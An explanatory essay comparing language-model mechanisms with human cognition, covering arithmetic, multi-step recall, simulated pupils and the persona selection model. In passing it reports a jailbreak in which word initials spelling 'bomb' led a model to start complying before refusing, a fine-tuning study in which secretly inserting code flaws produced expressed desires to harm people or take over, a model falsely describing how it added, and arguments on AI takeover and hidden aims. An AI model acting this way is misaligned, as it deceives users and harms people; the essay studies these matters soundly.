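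Dehaene, a neuroscientist, explains such cases by proposing that the brain represents numbers as written digits, as words and as approximate quantities. This gives people two ways to solve a problem like 4 + 2. They can put it into words, "four plus two", and complete the phrase from memory. Or they can combine the two quantities and then name the result, which they mostly do when they haven't memorised the answer, as with many subtractions.

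Two other patients had nearly opposite problems. One, with damage deep in the left hemisphere, had trouble with memorised facts such as 3 × 3, and with the alphabet, nursery rhymes and prayers. This patient could still compare numbers and do simple additions and subtractions. The other still knew 2 + 2 and 3 × 3 but got 75 per cent of simple subtractions wrong. This second patient answered 3 for 3 − 1 and said that 3 was halfway between 4 and 8.

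These cases roughly parallel the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers could disable the calculation of the exact last digit and leave the estimate mostly intact. A stroke is much less precise than an intervention on a network, and patients may find ways to compensate before anyone tests them. Still, opposite losses in different patients would be hard to explain if a single process handled both exact and approximate arithmetic.

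Healthy people show a similar division. Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) trained bilingual people on new number facts and found that language mattered for large exact numbers but not for approximate ones. MIT News described an experiment of this kind in which people solved exact problems such as 57 + 43 faster in the language they had trained in, whether or not it was their first language. The language made no difference for approximate sums.

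People also seem to use approximate quantities when they don't need to. The first digit is enough to show that 51 and 59 are both less than 65. Yet people take longer to decide that 59 is less than 65 than that 51 is, as if they were comparing two nearly equal lengths.

### How adults add

Adults use several methods even for small sums. *Decade effects in mental addition* (Neth and Payne, 2025), in its review of earlier research, gives the example of 3 + 6, which someone might remember or work out by counting up three from 6. People often split 6 + 7 into 6 + 4 = 10 and 10 + 3 = 13. For 48 + 25, they may add 50 and 25, then subtract 2. The same method turns 36 + 59 into 36 + 60 − 1, which requires no carrying.

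In Neth and Payne's experiments, 21 students added lists of single digits in their heads. The students found lists easier when some steps led exactly to a round number, as 15 + 5 does. When they could see two of the numbers at once, they tended to add them in an order that took advantage of this.

Carrying makes people slower and less accurate at addition. *Categorical and continuous*, a study of the brain activity involved in carrying, supports the view that people represent tens and units separately and then combine them, which takes more work when there is a carry. In Dehaene's account of how people compare a number with 65, by contrast, they treat the whole number as one quantity. People may represent numbers differently in different tasks.

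One person can also use several methods for the same kind of problem. Science News' *Learning in Waves* describes psychologist Robert Siegler's view that children have several strategies at any one time, and that some become more common while others become less so. So there is no single human algorithm for 36 + 59 to compare with the network's.

### What the network's addition shares with mental arithmetic

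The network and people both rely on memorised sums of single digits. But someone who remembers that 6 + 9 is 15 knows both digits, while the network's lookup feature gives only the 5, so the estimate near 92 determines the tens digit of the final answer.

That estimate resembles the sense of quantity that Dehaene's patient kept. People can use such an estimate to check a sum, and would probably notice that 36 + 59 can't be 45. But none of the research described here shows people getting the last digit from a table and using a separate estimate to choose among the numbers ending in that digit.

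The network's method of addition would often work poorly for a person. Dehaene explains in *Origins of Mathematical Intuitions* that the sense of quantity follows Weber's law, which means that the smallest difference people can reliably detect grows in proportion to the quantities. The network's method needs an estimate within 5 of the true sum, which is about 5 per cent for 36 + 59 but about 0.5 per cent for 436 + 559.

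*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier findings that language models, like people, distinguish two numbers less clearly when the numbers are close together or large. Such studies compare distances between a model's internal vectors with people's response times, so the result depends on the assumption that vector distance is a valid proxy for response time. The actual timing differs, because carrying a digit in addition slows people down, while a model's forward pass goes through the same layers with or without a carry.

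The network's addition has recognisable parts, and "inhuman" best describes how it combines them. The word is easier to defend for the open models where researchers found numbers represented as points on circles, since nothing in the psychological research suggests that people add by combining angles. But Dehaene and the other psychologists studied whole strategies and brain areas, and a method that looks strange in a network's individual features might also look strange in individual nerve cells.

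### How people misdescribe their own methods

Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim to have carried the 1 doesn't set it apart from people, who also sometimes describe their methods incorrectly. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) reports an experiment, published by Siegler and Stern in 1998, in which children often described their methods incorrectly.

German second-graders solved problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, where the answer is the first number. Of 39 children tested, 31 didn't use this shortcut in the first session and continued weekly, for eight sessions in total. After each problem, the researchers asked the child how they had solved it. If a child answered within four seconds and showed no sign of calculating, but said they had calculated the answer, the researchers classed this as unconscious use of the shortcut.

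Almost 90 per cent of the children used the shortcut in this way before they first reported using it. They averaged 12 seconds per problem on the three problems before their first unconscious use, and less than 3 seconds on the problem where they first used it. The second figure is low partly because of the four-second rule, but the drop is large enough to suggest a real change of method. Most children reported the shortcut within five problems of first using it, so they evidently had the words to describe it.

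Some of the false reports may have been partly true. Siegler later helped build a computer simulation of the experiment with only two strategies, full calculation and the shortcut. In it, the shortcut interrupts the calculation at earlier and earlier points, so a child who said "I added them" may have started to add. In the simulation, a child can describe a strategy only once the number of times they have used it, multiplied by how long it usually takes, passes a threshold, so a quick new method goes unreported at first.

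Adults can be wrong about their reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that position had influenced them.

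Critics have questioned whether the shoppers left out anything they could have known. Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that people can detect the effect of a condition in such experiments only by comparing many participants, while each participant sees only their own case. In 2014, Newell and Shanks suggested that the shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed at least as good as the one before. If so, they were right to say they had judged the quality, and position mattered only because it determined which pair they saw last.

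People's reports are also often accurate. Siegler notes that even five-year-olds can generally say how they solved a problem if someone asks right afterwards. The children who misreported the shortcut described a method they had used many times and may have begun to use again. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description, by contrast, probably came from people's explanations.

*Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, an essay on the blog Experience Machines, argues that people and language models both make things up and misjudge themselves, but that the patterns of their errors differ and the causes probably do too. It recommends studying these differences instead of dismissing them on the grounds that people make mistakes too. A false explanation is therefore not in itself a sign of an inhuman process, though it may arise differently in a model than in a person.

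### From Dallas to Austin

Some mechanisms that researchers have traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku look much more familiar than the way it adds numbers. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It could have learned to go straight from Dallas to Austin, but a person would probably think of Texas first.

The attribution graph suggests that the network reaches "Austin" by two paths. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capital cities to promote "Austin". The other is a shortcut that doesn't depend on the Texas step.

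Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original network. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the network named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The network answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

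Changing only the state changed the capital to match, which is strong evidence that the network uses the state as an intermediate step. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new place wasn't a US state, which suggests that the mechanism doesn't work the same way for every place.

In Buller's terms, "Texas" in the network has a counterpart in the thinking of a person who works out the answer in two steps. The match applies only to these steps, and the experiment doesn't show whether the network recalls that Austin is the capital of Texas the way people do.

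### A diagnosis

In another test, a user described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The user asked which one other symptom to check for. The Assistant suggested visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition.

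The user had not mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active in the network. Features for pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by features for blood pressure. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for other symptoms that would support the diagnosis. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which could also explain some of the symptoms, were active at the same time.

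When the researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those other disorders. The network had apparently switched to its second diagnosis. This change is better evidence that the network had used the diagnosis of preeclampsia than the Assistant's explanation is. The Assistant mentioned preeclampsia only after answering and could have inferred it from the text.

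Lindsey and colleagues write that the process mirrors clinical thinking. They compared it with diagnosis as medical students learn it (form a hypothesis, consider alternatives and look for a symptom that would distinguish them), not with recordings or reports of doctors at work.

The patient also had textbook symptoms. Another was tired and short of breath and had swollen ankles, and the Assistant suggested asking about chest pain. The question was sensible, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the network had weighed the possible diagnoses against each other. More generally, they found that the network used many heuristics in parallel, some less medically sound than others.

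### A word the network spelled without recognising it

Sometimes the network lacks an intermediate step that a person would probably have. In a test of the network's safety training, a user gave it four words whose initials spell "bomb" and asked it to combine them and explain how to make one. The network wrote "BOMB" and began to comply before the Assistant broke off and refused.

In the graph, several operations each extracted the first letter of one word and promoted outputs that contained that letter. The graph showed nothing that combined the letters into the idea of a bomb before the network wrote "BOMB". About 10 per cent of the time, the network would have written something like "BOMBO" or "BOMOB" instead.

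Even after writing the word "bomb", the network didn't immediately connect it with the request to make one. When the researchers activated a feature representing bomb-making at that point, the network could refuse at once. A person putting the same letters together would probably notice the word by the time they finished.

This looks less human than the diagnosis, although the same network does both and both involve connecting pieces of information in the prompt. So we can infer little about how the network handles one task from finding a human-like process in another.

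### Predicting brain activity from a language model

Some researchers compare networks with brains directly. In a typical study, people read or listen to text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity, and researchers run a language model on the same text. They use part of the data to fit weights that predict the brain's response at each location from the model's activity. They then test how well these weights predict the brain's responses in the rest of the data.

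Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't predict them completely. Researchers therefore often report results as a share of the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score the data allow. If the ceiling is a correlation of 0.4, a model that reaches 0.36 scores 90 per cent.

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models predicted nearly 100 per cent of the explainable variation in brain responses to sentences. A reader commenting on *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* cited that study and about ten others as evidence that models represent meaning much as people do. The reader was persuaded by the variety of methods and recordings, and didn't consider any single study decisive.

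The post's author thought the studies were more relevant to the brain's language areas than to human thinking as a whole, and added that two systems can have a similar structure without working in the same way. The reader had also listed *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, which explains the results differently. It proposes that a network trained to predict words learns features that are useful for many language tasks. These features could match brain activity even if the brain doesn't work by predicting words.

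A match can also come from much simpler information. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed data from the study by Schrimpf and colleagues. In the dataset they examined most closely, sentence length, sentence position in the passage and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what the language model could predict. They also found that the usual way of dividing the data had inflated the scores. Brain responses recorded close together in time resemble each other, and the earlier analysis had split them between the fitting and testing data.

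The result can also depend partly on the method used to convert one kind of activity into the other. In *Path to Intelligence* (Ngo, Sun and colleagues, 2025), people with electrodes in their brains watched a target that changed colour after either half a second or one and a half seconds, and pressed a button when it did. The researchers turned each trial into text, with one entry for every hundredth of a second, and gave a language model several examples before a new trial.

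The researchers could convert the model's activity into signals that roughly followed the brain recordings. They call the conversion linear, but part of it was a multilayer network, which could have learned much of the pattern on its own. They also measured when the difference between short and long trials was greatest in the brain and in the converted activity. In one part of the trial, these two times differed by at most 50 milliseconds in 29 per cent of cases and by at most 250 milliseconds in 85 per cent. In a later part, the figures were 7 and 42 per cent.

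Even if a network's activity closely matched a person's brain activity, the two could be using different algorithms. Suppose researchers recorded the brain activity of someone adding 36 and 59 by column addition, and compared it with a network that combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit. Both would have to represent 36, 59 and 95 in some form, so the network's activity could predict much of the brain's. It might even predict brain activity that reflected the carry, just as probes can find a carry that a network doesn't use.

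### Similar representations, different conclusions

The dispute over these studies is partly about how much to conclude from a resemblance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has cited neuroscience research as evidence that AI systems and brains converge on similar ways of representing the world. In *LLMs are not like you and me—and never will be*, Marcus acknowledges some similarities but denies that language models are basically like people.

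Futrell and Mahowald (2026) take a middle position in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to linguists and other researchers. Some of those researchers thought language models work too differently from people to teach us about human language, and some of these critics used Marr's levels to argue that a model can match human behaviour without sharing the algorithm that people use.

Futrell and Mahowald agree that language models don't replace theories of language, but think the models can suggest hypotheses about the brain. They point out that other neural networks have striking parallels with the human visual system. They also cite work suggesting that transformers are closer than researchers might have expected to models of how people use working memory to understand sentences.

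Similar representations in a network and a brain seem to be a good reason to look for a shared process, but researchers still need to test whether there is one. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing several models, including some with parts removed, to find out which properties a model needs in order to match people. If a model matches the brain equally well after losing the part that does addition, the match can't be evidence that the brain adds the way the model does.

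### Centaur

Binz and colleagues built Centaur specifically to predict human behaviour, by further training a language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. According to Richardson and colleagues, Centaur predicted behaviour in tasks outside its training better than models that psychologists had designed for those tasks.

This is impressive evidence that Centaur can reproduce human choices, and it covers far more tasks than most comparisons do. Shah and colleagues note that such breadth makes it harder to explain a match by chance or by the quirks of one experiment. But the evidence doesn't settle whether Centaur reaches those choices the way people do.

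Richardson and colleagues summarise several reasons for doubt. In one test, Centaur stopped matching people after small wording changes that altered what the task meant to them. In another, it often still predicted people's choices when researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading. A person who never saw the instructions wouldn't know what to do, so Centaur seems to have relied on other clues, perhaps by predicting later choices from earlier ones.

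Other researchers compared models with people on the process of choosing as well as the choices. Centaur behaved more like people than agents built from the most capable current models did, but the researchers could still tell it apart from people. Training a model directly on measures of the process made it more like people on the tasks used in training, but only slightly more on new tasks.

Richardson and colleagues conclude that Centaur's processes resemble people's in some ways, but that Centaur is at most weakly equivalent to people. The criticisms support this for the tasks tested, but they are based on Centaur's behaviour and don't identify the algorithm it uses instead. They also show that training a model on more human data won't necessarily make it use human methods, even when the training rewards it for predicting individual people's choices.

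### Which mechanisms researchers find and publicise

The examples so far are too few and too selectively chosen to show how much of a network's computation resembles human thinking. Features are easiest to label when they respond to concepts people already have, such as Texas or preeclampsia. A feature that responds to something nobody has a word for is more likely to go unlabelled or get a misleading label.

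The same bias can affect whole mechanisms. If half of 100 mechanisms are human-like, and researchers can make sense of 40 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the rest, they will understand 20 human-like mechanisms and 5 others. Together these make up a quarter of the total, which is about the share of prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight. Four-fifths of the mechanisms they understood would look human, although only half of all the mechanisms were. These proportions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

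Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling their cases a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools. Their diagrams also simplify the graphs in ways that depend on their judgement. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, which makes it harder to adjust a label to fit a result. But this doesn't help with mechanisms they couldn't label.

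Cases where a network's internal process differs from a person's get more publicity than cases where the two are similar. A network that adds using parallel estimates, but whose explanation describes carrying the 1, makes a better story than one that finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas. Differences are also easier to notice in addition because it has a well-known standard method. A network could diagnose patients in an equally unusual way without anyone noticing, because doctors' reasoning is harder to write down as a fixed series of steps.

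These two biases needn't cancel out. The first affects which mechanisms researchers can understand, and the second affects which of those most people hear about. Someone who knows only the addition case may think the networks are stranger than they are, and someone who reads through the labelled features may think they are more human than they are.

For a better estimate, researchers would have to choose varied prompts before tracing any of them and report the ones they couldn't explain. They could also ask people to solve the same problems and record their steps, response times and errors. Lindsey and colleagues say that many of their findings surprised them, but that they didn't register their predictions in advance or make a blinded comparison. If they had, other researchers could judge how often the network's steps differed from what people expected, at least for the prompts where the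 tracing worked.

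## Whether simulated characters are human-level

Someone who calls a simulated character human-level may mean that it performs as well as a person, that it makes the same mistakes, that its words come from the same process, or that it can do no more than a person can. These properties usually occur together in people. For example, a child's method of adding produces both right and wrong answers and limits which sums the child can do. A language model can have some of these properties without the others, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the rest.

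Suppose that a trainee teacher practises on a chatbot that plays Mia, an eight-year-old who knows column addition but always forgets to carry. Mia correctly answers 88 for 36 + 52, but answers 85 instead of 95 for 36 + 59. We could compare her with a real child who has the same habit in four ways:

- Results: Mia gets as many sums right as the child.
- Pattern of strengths and errors: she gets the same sums right and gives the same wrong answers to the rest.
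- Process: the network reaches 85 as the child does, by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, losing the 1 and adding 3 and 5.
- Limits: Mia can't do anything that is beyond the child, such as long division.

Her results, errors and limits appear in what she writes. The process takes place in the predictor, so the trainee teacher can't see it.

### Scores and mistakes

People who build simulated pupils rely on the pattern of errors as well as the score. A teacher can't practise correcting Mia unless she makes the mistakes a child would make, and a test developer who uses simulated pupils to judge how hard a question is needs them to struggle with the same questions that real pupils do.

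Language models asked to act like a child can still score much higher than real children. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) told six models to answer reading questions as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader who might not always be right. They compared the results with more than 71,000 answers from 2,359 real pupils aged 8 to 11. The half of the pupils used for the comparison averaged 69 per cent, while the models scored between 95.6 and 98.5 per cent.

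The claim of equal results fails here because the characters do too well, and their scores also vary too little. On a measure where 0 means that two groups have the same spread of scores, two halves of the real pupil group differed by 0.006. The models differed from the real pupils by 0.634 to 0.773, which is more than random guessing did (0.518).

Balog and Bakken came closer to children's real scores by having the model first select a limited number of statements from the text, then answer using only those, much as a young reader can keep only so much in mind. This makes the results more childlike, but it doesn't show that the network reads as a child does.

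Models can also learn human patterns of error if someone supplies them, though a model that writes like a child won't necessarily make a child's mistakes. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 could produce a realistic mixture of students' programming bugs only when it was given descriptions of common errors and their usual frequencies. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) lists several projects that trained models further to predict pupils' mistakes in mathematics.

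In *Too Smart for Its Own Good*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils much like Mia. In 130 conversations with teachers, chatbots played a first-grader learning to add, a third-grader learning to subtract by exchanging a ten for ten ones, and a fifth-grader investigating a mystery substance. Each chatbot had a written profile of what its pupil knew and misunderstood.

In 66.9 per cent of the subtraction pupil's departures from its profile, it showed knowledge or methods it shouldn't have had. In 12.4 per cent, it was too aware of its own thinking, for example by recognising a misconception it was supposed to hold. For the first-grader, the figures were 36.5 and 7.7 per cent, so excessive competence accounted for less than half of its departures. These figures don't measure how often the pupils slipped overall, because the researchers chose conversations with at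 least one departure.

They then repeated questions that had drawn overly competent answers. GPT-5.3-chat, which had originally played the subtraction pupil, broke the profile again in 61.7 per cent of tests when given only the question, and in 70 to 90 per cent when also given the earlier conversation, depending on how the researchers presented it. Testing only isolated questions would therefore have made the pupil look more childlike than it was.

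Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally broke the profile less often, whereas in Balog and Bakken's test the more capable models were less like children. The instructions may explain the difference. A capable model can follow a detailed profile closely, but a model told only to act like a fifth-grader has to work out which questions a child would get wrong. Xu and colleagues also found that more reasoning didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly less often when it received a single question, but more often when it received the conversation.

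### Two ways to forget a carry

Even if Mia never slipped out of character, the network might reach 85 in a way no child does. It could add each column and ignore the carry, as a child would, or it could work out the right answer, 95, and subtract ten whenever the units add up to ten or more. These methods give the same answer for any two numbers below 100, so testing such sums couldn't distinguish them. But for 367 + 285, a child who forgets both carries writes 542, while subtracting ten from the right answer, 652, gives 642.

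This is only an illustration, since I know of no study that has traced how a network plays such a pupil.

Still, if the network did subtract ten, Mia would give the same answers as the child on two-digit sums, including the wrong ones, but she might not on longer sums. A teacher who has watched a real child forget the carry in ten small sums can predict that the child will answer 542 on the longer one, because the same habit will produce that answer. To predict 542 from Mia, the teacher would also have to know that the network drops the carry.

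A child who can explain carrying and gets ten two-digit sums right can probably manage three digits, because the explanation describes the method. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of carrying doesn't support the same inference, because it doesn't describe how the model adds. An inhuman process can produce the same results as a human one, but it weakens any inference from human-like text to human weaknesses or to human reliability on unfamiliar problems.

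*Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, a post from April 2023, defends a limited version of the claim about process. It proposes building capable systems by linking many short language model outputs into a long chain of written reasoning, and describes such systems as simulating human thinking internally as well as externally. "Internally" here refers to the written chain, and the post accepts that the network behind each step thinks in a very non-human way. The studies of written arithmetic partly support this view, since a written carry can serve the same function as a child's carry, but models sometimes ignore the steps they have written.

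### The actress and her part

Yudkowsky uses an analogy to distinguish a character's abilities from the predictor's. An actress who knows you well enough to predict your errors can make them on stage when she plays you, but that doesn't make her as error-prone as you are. Similarly, an actress playing Mia says 85 because she has worked out that Mia would say it, and she may know that the answer is 95.

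The analogy with an actress playing Mia gives a good reason not to infer the network's limits from the character's, but it can mislead in other ways. An actress has a life and aims of her own offstage, and a network doesn't need either to predict Mia's sums. A network can also be less capable than the character it plays, unlike an actress playing Mia, as when a supposedly competent Assistant miscounts the letters in a word.

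A correct answer that is hard to guess is evidence of what the network can do. If a character multiplies 8,493 by 7 and gets 59,451, the network must have worked out the product, remembered it or obtained it from a tool. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence about the network's abilities, because the network may be able to produce the right answer but predict that the character would get it wrong.

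*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* leaves open whether any of this matters to someone who only deals with the character. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between two invented speakers, takes up that question. Doomimir, the pessimist, says that being able to predict a conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. Simplicia asks why the same reasoning wouldn't imply that a network can predict the answers to modular arithmetic without doing modular arithmetic. Doomimir replies that the cases differ because being drunk involves more than knowledge and modular arithmetic doesn't.

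Simplicia answers that safety requires only the right behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the actress is really drunk as long as she stays in character. Simplicia adds that image generators can do a commissioned artist's job even though they don't work like human artists inside.

This reply is loosely functionalist, in that a character is defined by what it does, however the network produces that behavior. Not all functionalist philosophers of mind would accept it in this form, because they usually also care about how inner states affect one another. The reply is convincing for arithmetic, since a network that correctly answers all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 is adding, whether or not it carries digits.

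But a character's behaviour includes what it would do in situations nobody has tried. Doomimir argues that a system trained to look good in some situations can behave differently in others. They discuss an AI trained to play a video game, which learned to go to the right-hand edge of each level, where the coin had always been, and often kept going there after the coin was moved. Simplicia replies that the designers could fix this by moving the coin in a small share of the training levels, and that hidden differences must show up in behaviour under some conditions.

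That last point is right, but it explains why the process matters to a functionalist. If Mia would answer 642 for 367 + 285, she doesn't do what the child does, even if nobody ever asks her. Someone who knew that the network subtracts ten could predict the difference without happening to ask the right question. The simulated pupils that Xu and colleagues studied also fail the functionalist's test, since they visibly stopped behaving like the children they were playing.

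### Whether imitation sets a limit

*Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* also defends a version of the claim about limits. It argues that predicting human text puts less pressure on a system to surpass people than reinforcement learning does, because reinforcement learning rewards success at a task. For example, a program trained to predict human chess moves is weaker than AlphaZero, which was trained to win. The post says that language models may eventually surpass people, but that their abilities will probably remain anchored in human ones. It argues that training to predict human text does not push a model to learn a fact that no human has known and that doesn't affect how people think.

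*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a counterexample, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares, to the idea that human ability is a strict ceiling for models trained to predict human text. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease that they don't understand. The doctors only have to record what happened, but a model will predict the next line better if it learns how the disease develops. So a fact that no human knows can help a model predict what humans write. The example doesn't rule out the more cautious claim that prediction pushes models beyond human ability less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

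Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, use the idea of imitation to argue that some advanced AI systems would be unlikely to cause human extinction:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction.
2. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human.
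3. An advanced system trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well.
4. Such a system would therefore probably not do this.

The argument requires only that the behaviour be hard to distinguish from a person's, not that a human process produce it. Cohen and Hutter also reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion, most of which describe how some part of the system might take over the system's behaviour to pursue its own goals.

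One reader agreed with the conclusion but objected that nobody has controlled humanity because nobody could, so this history tells us little about who would want to. Another replied that few people want that much power, that people usually gain power gradually, and that a good imitation of a person would do the same. The first reader answered that people gain power gradually because their abilities are limited, regardless of what they want.

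The objection is strong because it separates human motives from limited power as reasons an imitator might be safe. A child who has never had a calculator has never cheated with one, but that doesn't show she wouldn't. If an imitator's abilities are greater than any person's, we have to rely on its motives, and there is no record of how people behave with such abilities. The objection weakens Cohen and Hutter's point about extinction less, since very few people would want everyone to die even if they could bring it about.

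An inhuman process makes their third step less certain. The imitation would have to remain good in situations unlike those in the training data, where two systems with the same past behaviour but different methods may diverge, as with 542 and 642. Good imitation of ordinary text is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the network produced the text as people do, though this doesn't show that an imitator would do anything harmful.

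Cohen and Hutter also exclude systems trained to plan over the long term as competently as possible, which they consider dangerous. Developers now train assistants partly by reinforcement learning, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to those assistants. Similarly, *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* predicted that language models would not act as agents, but a later comment on the post notes that people deliberately built systems around them that do.

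### Fifty physics problems

Current assistants outperform people at some tasks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs, gave the correct final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under three dollars each. Without web access, it answered 46 correctly.

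The problems covered subjects from fluid flow to black holes, and Chandra and colleagues don't believe any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Astra failed one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. The person who set the problem already knew the equation. Chandra and colleagues initially thought Astra had got several others wrong too, but when they checked with the experts, they found that Astra's answers were correct and the experts' solutions contained subtle errors.

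This refutes the claim that the Assistant's abilities stay within those of a single person. It also counts against the claim that the Assistant has a human pattern of strengths, since no physicist has that range. The results are at least as good as an expert's on these calculations, so they support the claim that characters can match people's results, unless "match" means doing no better. They aren't evidence about the process that produced them, because the researchers graded only the final answers.

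These problems required known techniques and experts had already solved them, so solving them doesn't show that AI can exceed everything humans have achieved. But Chandra and colleagues also note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, so past human achievement isn't a limit either, at least in mathematics. These results don't refute the claim that training on prediction alone creates less pressure to exceed people, because these systems have had other training as well.

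The physicists' experience suggests that current agents are weaker at other parts of research. When asked for new problems, the agents tended to focus on details a person might find uninteresting. When a problem proved too hard, they were also poor at finding an easier one that was still worth solving. Chandra and colleagues couldn't measure this and accept that others may have had different experiences. If they are right, the agents calculate at an expert level but are poor at judging what is worth calculating, which would be unusual for a leading physicist.

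A network that can solve such problems can also be told to play Mia, and her 85 would then be no evidence of the upper limit of the network's abilities. "Human-level" can describe how one character performs on one kind of task, but it poorly describes everything a network can simulate.

### The persona selection model

The "persona selection model" is Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They therefore recommend predicting an assistant's behavior by asking what sort of person would say what the Assistant says. They recommend this reasoning for the character, not the network.

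The persona selection model has been used to explain a surprising result from further training. Researchers trained a language model to insert security flaws into code, and it began producing text that expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. On this account, someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training changes how the network represents the Assistant. The wider change didn't occur when the requests in the training data openly asked for insecure code, which fits the explanation because following such a request isn't a sign of malice.

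The explanation would be more convincing if it had been proposed before the result. Careless programmers write most insecure code, so the same kind of explanation could have accounted for a model that became careless but stayed friendly. However, the finding about openly requested code makes the explanation more plausible, because the model had learned to write much the same code in both cases.

The networks' internal features also provide evidence that the Assistant draws on characters learned in pretraining. Features that researchers identify in a pretrained network usually still work after post-training. In GPT-4o, the feature with the strongest control over the malicious behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening or weakening this feature changed the behaviour, so it helped cause the behaviour as well as detecting such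 characters.

Another study found a direction in networks' activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. It already existed in the pretrained networks, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. When researchers pushed the activity away from the Assistant, the models appeared to stop identifying as AI assistants.

These interventions are good evidence of reuse, but they don't show how complete it is. Marks and colleagues point out that some features appear only after post-training, although these made up less than 1 per cent of features in one study. Reused features may also be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are. Some reused features represent chatbots and video game characters, so not everything the Assistant inherits is human.

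A network may reuse the same representation of shyness for Mia, a girl in a novel and the Assistant, without representing shyness as a brain does. Marks and colleagues write that human ways of thinking seem to be the "native language" of assistants. That may be true of the traits and motives they discuss, but Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add numbers the way people do.

The persona selection model predicts what a character will try to do, not how well the network can do it, as its explanation of chatbots' odd mistakes implies. If a teacher is harsh, we can reasonably predict that Mia will become quiet, as a shy child in a story would. Thinking of her as a child helps less in predicting whether she will answer 542 or 642.

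### An actor or a simulation engine

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether understanding the Assistant character fully explains an AI assistant's behavior. In one of two opposing pictures they describe, the network behind the character is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. It plays the Assistant because this serves its own aims, so it could stop in unusual circumstances.

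In the other view, the network is like an operating system or a neutral simulation engine. Only the characters have aims, and the engine just works out what they would probably do. *janus simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a strict version in which punishing the network for simulating bad characters makes it start to simulate good ones. Marks and colleagues also allow for a looser version in which post-training adds something simple, such as a filter for certain content.

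They also describe an intermediate case, a network that has no elaborate plans but has learned when to switch characters. Suppose that Alice knows about events up to 2025 and Bob only up to 2020, and that developers train the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob wouldn't be lying, but the user would still get a false impression of what the system knows. Similarly, a network playing Mia might give a wrong answer because Mia doesn't know better, or switch to a more knowledgeable character when the teacher asks a hard question.

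Behaviour often fits both views. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the beginning of a document with instructions for making anthrax, outside any chat, it always changed the subject. The network might have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits might have spread to everything the network writes. The result counts against the strictest version of the engine view, in which the network only predicts text, because such a network should usually have continued the document.

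The arithmetic findings don't favour either picture. An engine can calculate in a way that none of its characters would, just as a physics simulation can move a child's arm without doing anything the child does. An actor with alien aims could add by carrying the one, and an unfamiliar method of adding doesn't imply any aim. Errors could be better evidence. If a network's mistakes in sums favoured the same outcome whichever character was speaking, and no character had a reason to want that outcome, this would be some evidence of an actor. But the addition errors that researchers have examined most closely cluster where a slightly wrong estimate would change a digit, as one would expect from an imprecise calculation with no aim behind it.
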